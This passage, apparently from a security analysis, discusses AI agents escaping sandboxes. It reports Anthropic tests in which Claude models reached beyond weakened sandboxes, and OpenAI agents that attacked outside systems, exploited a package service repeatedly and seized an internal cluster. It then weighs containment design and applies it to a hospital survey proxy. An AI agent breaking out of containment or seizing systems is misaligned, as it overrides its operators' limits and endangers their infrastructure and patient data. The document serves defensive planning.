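If the sandbox fails, a model that stays within its limits still provides some protection. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested this at Anthropic in November 2026 (*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*) by giving Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the rate fell to about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules.

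OpenAI similarly reports that, in preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and harness it uses in Codex cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

This layer is useful because it fails for different reasons than a firewall does. For example, a flaw in a package service doesn't change the system prompt. But both results come from companies testing their own models. The protection also depends on the prompt being true, and Anthropic's hacking exercises gave the models a wrong description of their environment.

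### Would a better sandbox have held?

In TechRadar, Coder's chief executive calls the escape a red herring and argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different result. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly describes the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Both work for companies that sell related products, but there is considerable evidence for their view. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for a service with a route to the internet, and an early warning didn't stop the run. In Anthropic's case, the route to the internet was open.

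But capable agents find faults in the controls themselves. According to ETV Bharat, Kaviani told Wired that models will keep finding unknown flaws even as companies strengthen their systems. OpenAI's agents escaped through the package service again soon after the company repaired it. Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes for a later version list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. Customers could not have fixed those flaws by changing their configuration before anyone knew about them.

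Configuration couldn't have prevented the flaws, but it largely determined what the agents gained by exploiting them. If the package service had been unable to contact the internet, taking it over would have given the agents a package server and a starting point for attacks on OpenAI's internal systems.

On 19 July, in activity separate from the Hugging Face attack, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster and created new connections between it and the internet. By then, a network limit that the cluster's administrators could change would have offered little protection. The outer limit has to run on a system that uses different credentials and that the inner system can't control.

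For the survey group, the proxy is the most likely place for such a flaw. A firewall on a separate machine that allows connections only to the three survey hosts would stop an intruder who controls the proxy from attacking the hospital's other systems or contacting a server elsewhere. It wouldn't stop the intruder from sending patient rows to an account on charts.example, because the consent check runs in the proxy.
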